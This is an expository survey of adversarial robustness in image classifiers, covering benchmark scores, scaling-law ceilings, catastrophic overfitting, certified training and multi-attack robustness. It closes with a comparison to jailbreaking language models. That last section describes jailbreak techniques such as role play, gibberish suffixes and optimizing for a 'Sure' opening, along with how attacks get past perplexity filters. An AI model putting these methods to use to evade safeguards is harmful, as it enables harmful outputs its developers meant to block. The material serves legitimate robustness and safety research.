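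The usual budget for ImageNet is 4/255, half that for CIFAR, so scores on the two are not comparable. Croce and Hein measured 27.6% for a ResNet-50 on 1,000 images, where its creators had reported 33.4%. Amini and colleagues report that the best score on the leaderboard had reached 59.56% by June 2024. They raised another network to 59.64% with MeanSparse, but a gain of 0.08 points under AutoAttack means little after what happened to their CIFAR scores. Larger training runs may well have gone higher, since *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) applies the same approach with more data and larger networks.

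### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* adds that comparison for 186 networks from RobustBench. The table gives the average clean accuracy of the ten most robust networks on each test, and the average loss in clean accuracy for all networks whose exact design has a published score under ordinary training.

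| Test | Best ordinary network | Ten most robust networks | Average loss against the same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 99.50% | 93.65% | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 99.50% | 93.80% | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 96.08% | 74.87% | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 91.00% | 77.94% | 8.52 points |

Bartoldson's network gets 6.3% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images wrong, about twelve times as many as the best ordinary network. That comparison exaggerates how much accuracy on unmodified images is lost by making a network robust, because the best ordinary networks often have newer designs and were trained on huge outside collections of images. The last column gives a fairer comparison, but it averages old and weak entries with recent ones and includes only ten networks for CIFAR-100.

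The trend is clearer within a single architecture, WRN-28-10. *VanillaBench* reports 96.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinarily trained version. The robust version by Carmon and colleagues was 6.3 points less accurate on clean images in 2019. Wang's 2023 version narrowed that gap to 3.6 points, and its robust accuracy was almost eight points higher than Carmon's. The 3.6-point gap may understate how much clean accuracy robust training loses, since Wang's network also trained on 20 million synthetic images and the ordinary one used none.

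## Can scale alone solve the problem, and what is the highest possible score?

The 2024 record of 73.71% came from a study of how much scale could raise robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 robust networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted curves to the results to predict what larger networks and more images would achieve. The curves level off near 90%. They then looked at the attacked images that still fooled their best network and found that people also misclassified many of them.

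### A formula for the loss

The experiment used eight Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million weights and seven sets of synthetic images. The sets ranged in quality from poor (an FID of 35.5, where lower is better) to the best available (1.65). Four had 100 million images each and the other three had 30 million each. Training used almost every image only once, so longer runs always used more data.

Bartoldson and colleagues took the form of their main formula from research on language models:

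$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

L is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. E is the loss that remains when network size and data are both unlimited. The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23.

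Image quality enters by changing two of the constants. With F for the FID of the training images:

$$E' = E\,(1+F)^{0.16}, \qquad B' = B\,(1+F)^{-0.28}$$

Worse generated images raise E′, the floor on the loss, and lower B′, so less of the loss depends on the number of images. When F = 0, the statistics of the generated images match those of real ones, and E′ and B′ equal the original constants.

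For the record run, with 366 million weights and 500 million training images at an FID of about 1.65, the three terms are roughly 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. A second fit converts loss to accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

This gives about 74% under PGD. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, which usually gives scores about a point lower than PGD, so the formula's prediction was slightly too low. One reason may be that an eighth of the images in that run were original CIFAR-10 images, which the formula doesn't account for. Most of the predicted loss is the floor, which neither a larger network nor more images of the same quality would remove.

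Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula's main constants to 40 runs on the best image set and its two quality exponents to runs on three other sets. The formula then accurately predicted the losses on two sets not used in the fitting. It fits the worst images badly, so they also tried a more complex formula in which extra data stops helping sooner when the images are poor. A third method traces the lowest loss reached at each level of compute.

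### Smaller networks and more images

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, compared with 6 × N × D for a language model. A Wide ResNet applies each filter at many places in the image, so each pass of an image through the network takes about 290 operations per weight. A round of adversarial training takes as much computation as 27 such passes, 20 of them for the ten attack steps.

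With a fixed amount of compute, doubling the network's size means halving the number of images. According to the formula, if the images are good, both should grow at about the same rate as compute increases. With the worst images, most extra compute should go to the network, because more bad data adds little.

All three methods imply that Wang's 2023 record network, with 267 million weights, was too large for the data it trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this with their smaller leaderboard network, which has 79 million weights. They trained it with the same compute as Wang's but on more images, and it scored almost a point higher. Another network, which trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%.

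A network half the best size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss. The extra training is worthwhile if the classifier will be used often, because a smaller network takes less compute to run.

### Where the curve levels off

According to the formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor. The table shows the PGD accuracies that follow from the published constants when compute is split optimally. AutoAttack accuracies would be about a percentage point lower.

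| Training operations | Best existing images (FID 1.65) | Perfect images (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 73% | 78% |
| 10²³ | 78% | 83% |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 86% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| No limit | 84% | 90% |

The 90% figure therefore assumes an unlimited supply of perfect images. With the best existing generator, the ceiling is about 84%. The more complex formula gives a ceiling of about 87% for perfect images.

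Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The record run used a little over 10²¹ operations, about 700 million times fewer. Taken literally, the formula never reaches their estimate of human performance, 90.46%, because its ceiling is 89.8%. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty, but the 10³⁰ figure is clearly only a rough guide.

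It is also a very long extrapolation. The runs behind the formula span about three orders of magnitude in compute, and 10³⁰ is more than nine orders beyond them. Another weakness is the conversion from loss to accuracy, a straight line fitted to networks that all scored below about 75%. The line reaches 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34, so a loss floor of 0.48 means an accuracy ceiling of 90% only if the line stays straight well beyond the tested range.

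The prediction of slow progress is better supported than the predicted ceiling because it requires only a modest extrapolation, from 10²¹ to 10²³ operations. That increase would add only about five points of robust accuracy.

### A different network design

The constants describe Wide ResNets trained with one recipe, so E includes errors that another recipe might avoid, along with those that no recipe could. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer, which has 302 million weights and saw about 500 million training images, counting repeats, provides a partial test. For a Wide ResNet with the same number of weights and training images, and the same image quality, the formula predicts about 73% accuracy under PGD. The transformer scored 75.0% under AutoAttack, even though its generated images came from a set of only 50 million.

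So a better design can beat the curve by a few points. The comparison is imperfect, because a weight in a transformer isn't equivalent to one in a Wide ResNet, and this run also mixed in real images. The result is still well below the predicted ceiling of about 83% for its images, so it doesn't show that the ceiling is wrong.

### An earlier and gloomier curve

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had already fitted a curve to 320 CIFAR-10 networks. They varied the network size, the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training, with or without a million synthetic images. They then took the best AutoAttack score at each level of compute and found

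$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 50.86 \times C^{0.01}$$

where C is the compute, in units they don't specify. Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by only 1.023. From their best score of 60.1%, that is a gain of 1.4 points.

Debenedetti and colleagues' curve implies that reaching 70.7% would require about ten million times more compute, though this is very approximate because the exponent is rounded. But Wang's network had already reached 70.7% earlier that year, using the same Wide ResNet design as their largest networks, five times as many epochs, and 50 million better images. The curve describes how robust accuracy improves with compute when the data hardly changes, so it is a poor guide to what is possible when the data improves too. Debenedetti and colleagues do point out that scaling works much better with extra data.

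Small details of training mattered as much as large amounts of compute. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a network from Gowal and colleagues that scored 63.58%, but theirs scored 59.92%, even though they checked their code and settings carefully. According to their curve, closing a gap of that size would take more than a hundred times as much compute. They ran each configuration only once, so their curve has no error bars.

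Unlike the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues, this curve has no floor or ceiling. It would eventually pass 100%, so it can't be used to estimate the highest possible score. But both studies conclude that getting robust classifiers by scaling up current methods takes a very large amount of compute.

### Scaling on ImageNet

Results on ImageNet look more encouraging. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual budget of 4/255, up from the previous best of 59.6%. The network is a vision transformer with a billion weights. It trained on ImageNet and on captioned pictures from a web collection of about 1.3 billion, and it processed about 5 billion images, including repeats.

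This took only about 12 times the compute of the previous best because the network trained mostly on shrunken images with a two-step attack, then briefly on larger images with a three-step attack. Using full-size images and the stronger attack throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

The researchers saw no sign of saturation, but they found that model size and data have to grow together, as on CIFAR-10. Moving from a large to a huge transformer added 0.2 points of accuracy under PGD with ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, and 2.2 points with a training set ten times larger.

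These results are consistent with the CIFAR-10 ceiling. The attack budget is half as large, the extra images are real photographs that carry new information, and robust training on ImageNet had started from a much smaller scale. A curve can also rise steadily for a long time before it nears its ceiling. Nobody seems to have measured the ceiling on ImageNet.

Later work builds on web-scale adversarial training. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that attacking the images throughout web-scale pre-training gives better robustness than a short round of adversarial training on ImageNet afterwards. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses the networks from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* as ready-made image encoders for models that answer questions about pictures.

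In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli (2025) compared 36 ordinary vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times more data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and ten times more weights lowered it by 13.4%. The attacks used random noise, masks, corruptions and changes of style, without access to the network's weights, so the results are weak evidence about robustness to worst-case attacks within a norm budget.

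A network can also use more compute when it answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that this can improve robustness considerably if training has prepared the model for it, though it mostly tests small models that handle both images and text.

All these studies also hold the attack roughly fixed. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) points out that many attacks get stronger with more compute, so robustness in practice depends on how attack and defence scale relative to each other. This matters less for CIFAR-10, where attacks stronger than AutoAttack have barely lowered the scores of plain adversarially trained networks.

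### Images that people get wrong

A ceiling below 100% could be an artifact of the fitted curve, or it could exist because some attacked images are impossible to classify correctly. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that the record network misclassified under AutoAttack. The network misclassifies about 632 of these even without an attack.

Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions, with no time limit, and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. They then labelled the clean versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that can read images, also labelled the attacked versions.

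The people got about 64% of the attacked images right on average, some 25 points less than on the clean versions. GPT-4 got 44%. To estimate a human score for the whole test, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get the other 7,371 images right. Adding the 1,675 attacked images that people got right gives (7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000, or 90.46%.

They call an attacked image invalid if people can no longer recognize its original class. In practice, they counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. For 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. One attacked image of a horse, for example, looks like a dog. Most of the rest were too unclear to recognize.

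| Images in the test | Record network | People (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| 9,273, without the invalid ones | 79.49% | 96.46% |

Removing the invalid images raises both scores by about six points and leaves the gap between them at about 17 points. People can recognize 1,902 of the 2,629 images that the network gets wrong. Invalid images may well limit the highest score, but they explain only about a quarter of the network's current errors.

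The rise in the human score is also partly built in, because the test for removing an image is that people got it wrong.

### Is 90% really the limit?

I would put more weight on the existence of invalid images than on the exact figure.

The few raters all worked on the project and had no special training for the task. They also misclassified roughly 11% of the clean versions, or about 300 images. Those errors account for three of the nine and a half points that people lose in the estimate, and an attack can't have caused them.

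The assumption about the other 7,371 images favours people, who would surely get a few of them wrong. The choice of attack also favours them, because AutoAttack optimized each change to fool the network, while the raters only saw the results. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the human figures don't show how people would do if attacked directly. The 90% estimate is better read as the share of attacked images that still fit their labels than as human robust accuracy.

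That share probably depends on the network under attack. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that images made to fool ordinary networks also raised people's error rates, but only when people saw them briefly. The raters in the 2024 study had no time limit. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, which found that images made to fool robust networks are better at fooling people. If that trend continues, better networks could lead to more invalid images and a ceiling below 90%.

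Other evidence supports the point that a small norm doesn't guarantee an unchanged class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), researchers altered 100 MNIST digits to change what people see, with a limit on the number of pixels they could change. At least 70% of the 40 human evaluators agreed on a new label for 55 of the digits, and on the original label for 34.

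A score above 90% is still mathematically possible, because CIFAR-10 images of different classes seem to be far enough apart for a classifier to give the original label throughout the region around every test image. But it would then have to label an altered picture of a horse "horse" even when everyone sees a dog. A classifier that labels images as people do would lose those points, and there is little reason to want them.

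The match between the two 90% figures is suggestive at most, because one comes from a curve whose ceiling ranges from 84% to 90% depending on the formula and the images, and the other depends on three raters and a generous assumption.

Invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks partly like a dog after the weaker ten-step attack used in training, but is still labeled "horse". Dong, Liu and Shang proposed this kind of label noise as a cause of robust overfitting, but nobody has yet measured how common it is.

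Bartoldson and colleagues recommend dropping invalid images from the test and designing attacks that produce only valid ones. Dropping invalid images is hard because their list of them comes from attacks on a single network. Another network would fail on different images, and people would have to check those too.

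## Does training against one attack protect against others?

Nearly all the scores so far come from attacks that stay within the limit used in training, usually a change of at most 8/255 to each pixel value. A different attack can search the same set of allowed changes more thoroughly, or it can make changes that the training attack never made, such as rotating the picture.

### How much of the allowed set does PGD training cover?

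PGD training uses only a tiny share of the allowed changes to each image. The network can resist other attacks only if training on those few changes also lowers the loss on the rest.

Mądry and colleagues found signs that training against one attack does protect against others. From many random starts, PGD reached local maxima with nearly equal losses, but these maxima were about as far apart as random points in the set of allowed perturbations, and in directions almost at right angles to one another. The loss at the maxima was much lower on an adversarially trained network than on an ordinary one, so training on one maximum at a time had apparently lowered the others too.

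The protection also extended to attacks not used in training. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was only 3.2 points lower under a 30-step attack with a different loss than under the seven-step PGD used in training. It was 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack.

Very small networks can be checked exactly. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) used integer programming to check whether any allowed change to each image could fool a small MNIST classifier. The classifier was trained with PGD at a budget of 0.3 and checked at 0.1. Its robust accuracy was 97.7% against PGD and 96.7% under the exact method, so PGD missed a successful attack on only about one image in a hundred. This is a mild test, because the budget was a third of the one used in training. The exact method takes too long at 0.3 or on larger images.

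### Catastrophic overfitting

Coverage can also fail completely inside the allowed set. Training is much cheaper with a single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by the full budget at once:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

Adversarial training with a single-step attack takes two gradient computations per batch, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD. It often works for a while and then collapses, a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting.

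Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded the collapse on a ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero within a single epoch, while accuracy under the single-step attack used in training jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

A single-step attack uses the gradient at the original image, so it finds the worst allowed change only if the loss is close to linear across all the allowed changes. Training against it can therefore lower the loss on the attacked image either by making the network stable under those changes or by making the loss curve so that the gradient points toward a harmless change.

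Suppose raising a pixel value increases the loss for the first four brightness levels and then lowers it again. The gradient at the original value points upwards, so the single-step attack raises the pixel by eight levels, where the loss is low. PGD moves two levels at a time and settles near four, where the loss is high. Wong and colleagues saw this pattern in real networks. On a collapsed network, PGD's changes tended to stop partway, while on a robust network most went to the edge of the allowed range.

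Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the bending with gradient alignment. This is the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point η within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

A value of 1 means the loss is linear, and 0 means the two gradients are unrelated. In the collapse, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. Until then, PGD's loss had never been more than 5% above the single-step loss, so the single-step attack had been almost as good as PGD.

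The failure doesn't require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it with one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies fine noise, and its weights had grown very large. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't trace the failure to individual filters in deep networks.

The collapse may be sudden because of a feedback loop. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* describes "abnormal" attacked images, which fail to mislead the network they were made for. Training on them distorts the boundary between classes a little more, and the distortion produces more such images. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the collapse came at the ninth epoch.

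### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong and colleagues found that starting the single step from a random point within the budget often prevents the collapse. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, tested with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
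| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The single-step runs took about 12 minutes each, and the PGD run took 69. Attacking one batch of training images with five-step PGD after every epoch was enough to detect the collapse in time to stop a run. But the stopped network's clean accuracy was 14 points lower, because the collapse came before training had finished.

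A random start may help because it makes the training perturbations more varied. A single step from the original image always ends in a corner of the allowed set, with every value changed by the full budget, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running ten-step PGD and then pushing every perturbation out to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so corner perturbations are enough if the attack finds the right ones.

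Their own explanation is that a random start makes the total change shorter, and the linear approximation is better over shorter distances. For a step of size α and an image with d values, the average length of the change is at most

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

With a budget of 8/255, a random start followed by a step of 10/255 is equivalent to moving every value by about 7/255. With a step of 16/255, the equivalent move is the full 8/255, which is consistent with the zero in the table. They then dropped the random start and used a step of 7/255. With early stopping in every run, this reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for the full 8/255 step.

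*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests that a random start also helps by letting a network recover after a collapse has begun. Training without random starts also worked if a few batches of PGD followed each collapse. A random start only delays the collapse, though, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70 in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022). It also fails at larger perturbation budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it extended the working range from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero again at 10/255.

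### Keeping the loss straight

If bending causes the collapse, penalizing bending should prevent it. GradAlign, the remedy Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose, adds a term to the loss that grows as gradient alignment falls. With this term, single-step training did not collapse over 200 epochs at 8/255, nor did it collapse at budgets as large as 32/255. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because the penalty doesn't change the attack.

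Training with GradAlign takes about three times as long as plain single-step training. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that aligning the network's outputs instead of its gradients takes half the time and works better. It also reports that just adding noise to the training images is enough to keep the loss nearly linear.

Even when single-step training doesn't collapse, it produces somewhat less robust networks than PGD training. RobustBench lists the two groups' ResNet-18 networks at 43.2% robust accuracy with random starts and 43.9% with GradAlign. An early-stopped PGD network of the same design scored 47.9% in the temporal ensembling experiments described earlier, though with a different training schedule.

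The long GradAlign runs avoided catastrophic overfitting, but their robust accuracy on test images still declined slightly after 30 epochs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting are distinct problems. The Sydney thesis that describes abnormal images, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement*, argues that both stem from memorizing particular training patterns too strongly. The two views are compatible, since similar memorization could harm a model in different ways.

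The ImageNet results fit this account less well. Single-step training didn't collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255 it collapsed with a random start but not without one, the reverse of what happened on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat these runs, so the result may be due to chance.

Using more attack steps in training reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Training with two-step PGD also collapses, though at larger perturbation budgets than single-step training. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a 2025 paper in which Li and co-authors found misleading gradients even in networks trained with TRADES, for some choices of batch size, learning rate and β.

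### Certified training

For each training image, certified training computes an upper limit on the loss over all allowed changes and adjusts the weights to lower that limit. It does this without searching for a change that fools the network. If the limit is low enough, no allowed change can fool the network on that image, including changes that no attack would find.

A simple way to get such a limit is to carry a range of possible values through the network. On the 0–255 scale, a pixel value of 100 with a budget of 8 can be anything from 92 to 108. If a unit in the next layer subtracts one such value from another, the result is between −16 and 16. Each layer's ranges follow from those of the layer before. The image has a certificate if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

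The ranges always contain the true values but are often far too wide. If two units both copy the same pixel and a later unit subtracts one from the other, the true result is always zero, but the calculation still gives −16 to 16. This excess width builds up from layer to layer, so an ordinary network gets almost no certificates. Certified training has to find weights that keep the ranges narrow, which restricts what the network can learn.

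You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, replace the loss on an attacked image with an expression that is never smaller, and report better robustness for several single-step methods. Their upper bound applies only to the change that the attack found, so it doesn't certify robustness to the other allowed changes.

A true certificate comes with a large loss of accuracy. The only CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench with a proven minimum robust accuracy, 32.2%, dates from 2020, has five layers, and classifies only 44.7% of clean test images correctly. Later methods have probably improved on this. The record network scores about 49 points higher on clean images and 41 points higher under attack, but its robust accuracy is not proven. Part of that lead comes from its larger size and extra training images.

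A certificate doesn't solve the problem of new images either, because it covers only the region around one image. A network could therefore have a certificate for every training image and for no others, like the memorizing classifier that Li and Li describe. The 32.2% comes from repeating the calculation on test images. When the network is in use, the same calculation can show that no allowed change to a new image would alter the network's answer, but not that the answer is right. This network is wrong on more than half of clean test images.

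### Changes outside the allowed set

A certificate for one set of changes also doesn't guarantee robustness to changes outside that set. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) calls an attacker unforeseen if, at test time, it can make every change allowed in training plus others. Robust accuracy against this attacker can't be higher than against the original one, and the size of any drop depends on what the network has learned.

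The simplest case is an attack with a larger perturbation budget than the one used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at a budget of 0.3. Its accuracy was at least as high at smaller budgets, but dropped sharply just above 0.3.

Changing the norm is different because neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, an ℓ2 attacker can change a single pixel value far more than the ℓ∞ limit allows, while an ℓ∞ attacker can change all the values at once by more than the ℓ2 limit allows.

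Some apparent transfer between norms is an artifact of the test. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network also resisted large ℓ2 attacks run with PGD. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) found that networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST mask their gradients for other norms, so attacks that follow those gradients miss changes that would succeed. Much of the reported ℓ2 resistance may therefore reflect PGD's failure to find such changes.

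Real attackers can do more than make small changes to pixel values. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a test for ImageNet classifiers from attacks not used in their training, including four new ones. They conclude that existing defences provide little robustness to such attacks, and that the usual ℓ∞ score gives a narrow picture of robustness. According to Tramèr and Boneh, earlier work had even found cases in which increasing robustness to ℓ∞ noise reduced robustness to small rotations and shifts.

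### Why two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh prove that such conflicts are unavoidable in a simple artificial problem where every input has one strong clue and many weak ones. For example, the strong clue could be +1 or −1 and match the class 95% of the time. There could be 10,000 weak clues, each averaging 0.02 for class +1 and −0.02 for class −1, with noise of standard deviation 1. The table shows the accuracy of two classifiers against two attackers.

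| Classifier | No attack | Each value may move by 0.04 (ℓ∞) | All changes together may total 2 (ℓ1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong clue | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Adds up the weak clues | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

No classifier can resist both attacks. The ℓ∞ attacker can lower every weak clue of a class +1 input by 0.04, which leaves it with the strong clue of class +1 and the weak clues of class −1. The ℓ1 attacker can produce the same input by flipping the strong clue of a class −1 input. The classifier can't tell the two cases apart, so it is wrong in one of them. Its average accuracy over the two attacks is therefore at most 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

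Shifting the picture creates nearly the same conflict. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong clue to any of 49 places. To resist shifts, a classifier has to ignore those places and rely on the weak clues, which ℓ∞ noise can reverse. The theorem shows that a conflict can exist, but photographs are far more complicated than the pictures it covers, so it doesn't establish how severe the conflict is on CIFAR-10.

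### Training against several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training a network against several kinds of attack at once. The first applies every attack to each image and trains on the result with the highest loss, and the second trains on all the results. Networks trained the first way usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained and tested on one kind of attack. This held for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, and for ℓ∞ noise combined with rotations and shifts.

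Results were much worse on MNIST with three norms. Separate networks can resist each norm well, but the one trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together reached only 52% accuracy when Tramèr and Boneh added attacks that don't use gradients. During training, it had learned to resist the ℓ∞ attack but only to mask its gradients for the other two. As in catastrophic overfitting, the network had learned to defeat the attack algorithm rather than resist the changes to the image, but it did so against multi-step attacks. Thresholding makes MNIST easy to defend in the ℓ∞ norm, but it seems to be a handicap when a network must resist all three.

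A network that resists each kind of change separately may still fail when an attacker mixes them, for example by using half the noise budget and half the rotation budget. Mixing perturbations bounded in different norms did not reduce the CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy further, as expected in theory when the loss is nearly linear. Mixing noise and rotation did reduce it further.

Each added attack also makes training take longer. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) reduces this time by choosing among the attacks at random instead of running all of them on every image. The idea is that training must cover every kind of change eventually but doesn't have to cover them all at once.

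Talluri summarizes two more recent studies by Dai and co-authors, who assume that new attacks will appear. The 2023 study tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Against the worst of these attacks, the networks did worse than random guessing, even where their average scores had improved. The 2025 study continued training networks as new attacks appeared, adding a penalty on their output scores to preserve robustness to earlier attacks. Across more than 100 combinations of attacks, networks trained this way lost less of that robustness, but the method doesn't guarantee robustness to kinds of attack that weren't used in training.

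Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 networks and found a 23.5-point gap between average robustness across several norms and worst-case robustness. The figure comes from a single-author preprint, and no one else appears to have checked it.

The next table compares the main losses on one scale. The first three rows each involve a single set of allowed perturbations, and the last two involve several.

| Training | Comparison | Loss in points |
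|---|---|---|
| PGD, small MNIST network | PGD against exact check, budget 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Seven-step PGD, CIFAR-10 | Training attack against AutoAttack | 6.0 |
| Single step, CIFAR-10, after the collapse | Training attack against PGD | 86.7 |
| Two kinds of attack together | Training on each kind separately | usually 5–10 |
| Leading CIFAR-10 networks (Talluri) | Average over norms against worst case | 23.5 |

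## Are norm-bounded image attacks the easiest case for training on found failures?

The best CIFAR-10 networks still misclassify about a quarter of test images under attack. Some researchers take this as a warning about other AI systems, because small changes to images look like an ideal case for finding failures and training on them. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has broken many published defences, makes this argument to AI alignment researchers in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. By his count, the field wrote about 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on this small problem.

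Carlini also says that accuracy under AutoAttack seemed on course in 2020 to reach about 90% within a few years, but then plateaued. The record did keep rising after 2020, though far too slowly to meet that projection.

### Images and language models compared

A natural comparison for image attacks is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to answer harmful requests its developer trained it to refuse. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that jailbreaks are harder than image attacks to define, defend against and evaluate.

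| Condition | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Harmful answers from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed attacks | Any change of up to 8/255 per value | Any text that fits in the prompt, sometimes changes to the weights |
| Search for failures | A few gradient computations | Human ingenuity, or automated search of uncertain strength |
| Right answer | The original label | A matter of judgement |
| Access for testing | The same as the attacker's | Full for the developer, often limited for others |
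| Measure of success | AutoAttack on 10,000 images | Verdicts by people or by another model |

#### The set of attacks

An image attacker has to stay close to the original picture because the correct label depends on what the picture shows. Replacing a cat with a dog isn't an attack, since "dog" is then the correct label. The norm bound is a rough way to make sure that the picture still shows a cat. A jailbreak has no original to stay close to, because bomb-making instructions are harmful whatever the prompt was.

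Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, note that the only firm limit on a prompt is how much text the model can take in. Attackers have used role play, very long prompts and strings of gibberish. An attacker who has the weights can also retrain the model or delete parts of it. It is also unclear what counts as an attack. If someone asks a model to repeat harmful text they typed in themselves, the output is harmful but reveals no new weakness.

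#### The search

Carlini points out that anyone who can train an image classifier can attack it, because training and attacking both use gradient descent. Ordinary software has no equivalent method, so people have to find many of its bugs one by one.

Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can't shift a token slightly in the direction of a gradient. Jain and colleagues estimate that an image attack takes one to five gradient computations. A leading text attack of 2023 needed 513,000 model evaluations to find a 20-token string. About the same number of gradient computations would cover a ten-step attack on every CIFAR-10 training image. Adversarial training generates fresh attacks at every training step, which is hardly practical when each attack takes that much computation.

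Some text attacks require less computation. Talluri cites one in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt and succeeds 60–80% of the time with about 20 queries. So finding some failure can be quick, but finding the worst one is harder, and Rando and colleagues report that people still do this better than automated methods.

A weak search also makes it hard to tell whether a defence works. Jain and colleagues tested a filter that rejects text a language model finds very improbable, and it caught practically all of the gibberish strings. When they made the attack search for more natural text as well, it soon succeeded no more often than the plain harmful request. They would expect an attack on images to meet both aims easily. The filter may be stronger on text, or the search may be too weak to beat it. Talluri describes a case where the search was too weak, and a better attack objective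 raised the success rate against a defended model from 2% to 50%.

#### The right answer and the test

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the norm limit as a way to carry labels over to new images. Every attacked image keeps the original image's label as its training target, without further labeling. With a language model, someone has to decide whether an answer was harmful and what the model should have said.

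Carlini knows of no mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Attack algorithms therefore often maximize the probability that the answer starts with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure". A model that resists this attack may still give a harmful answer that starts differently.

Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this:

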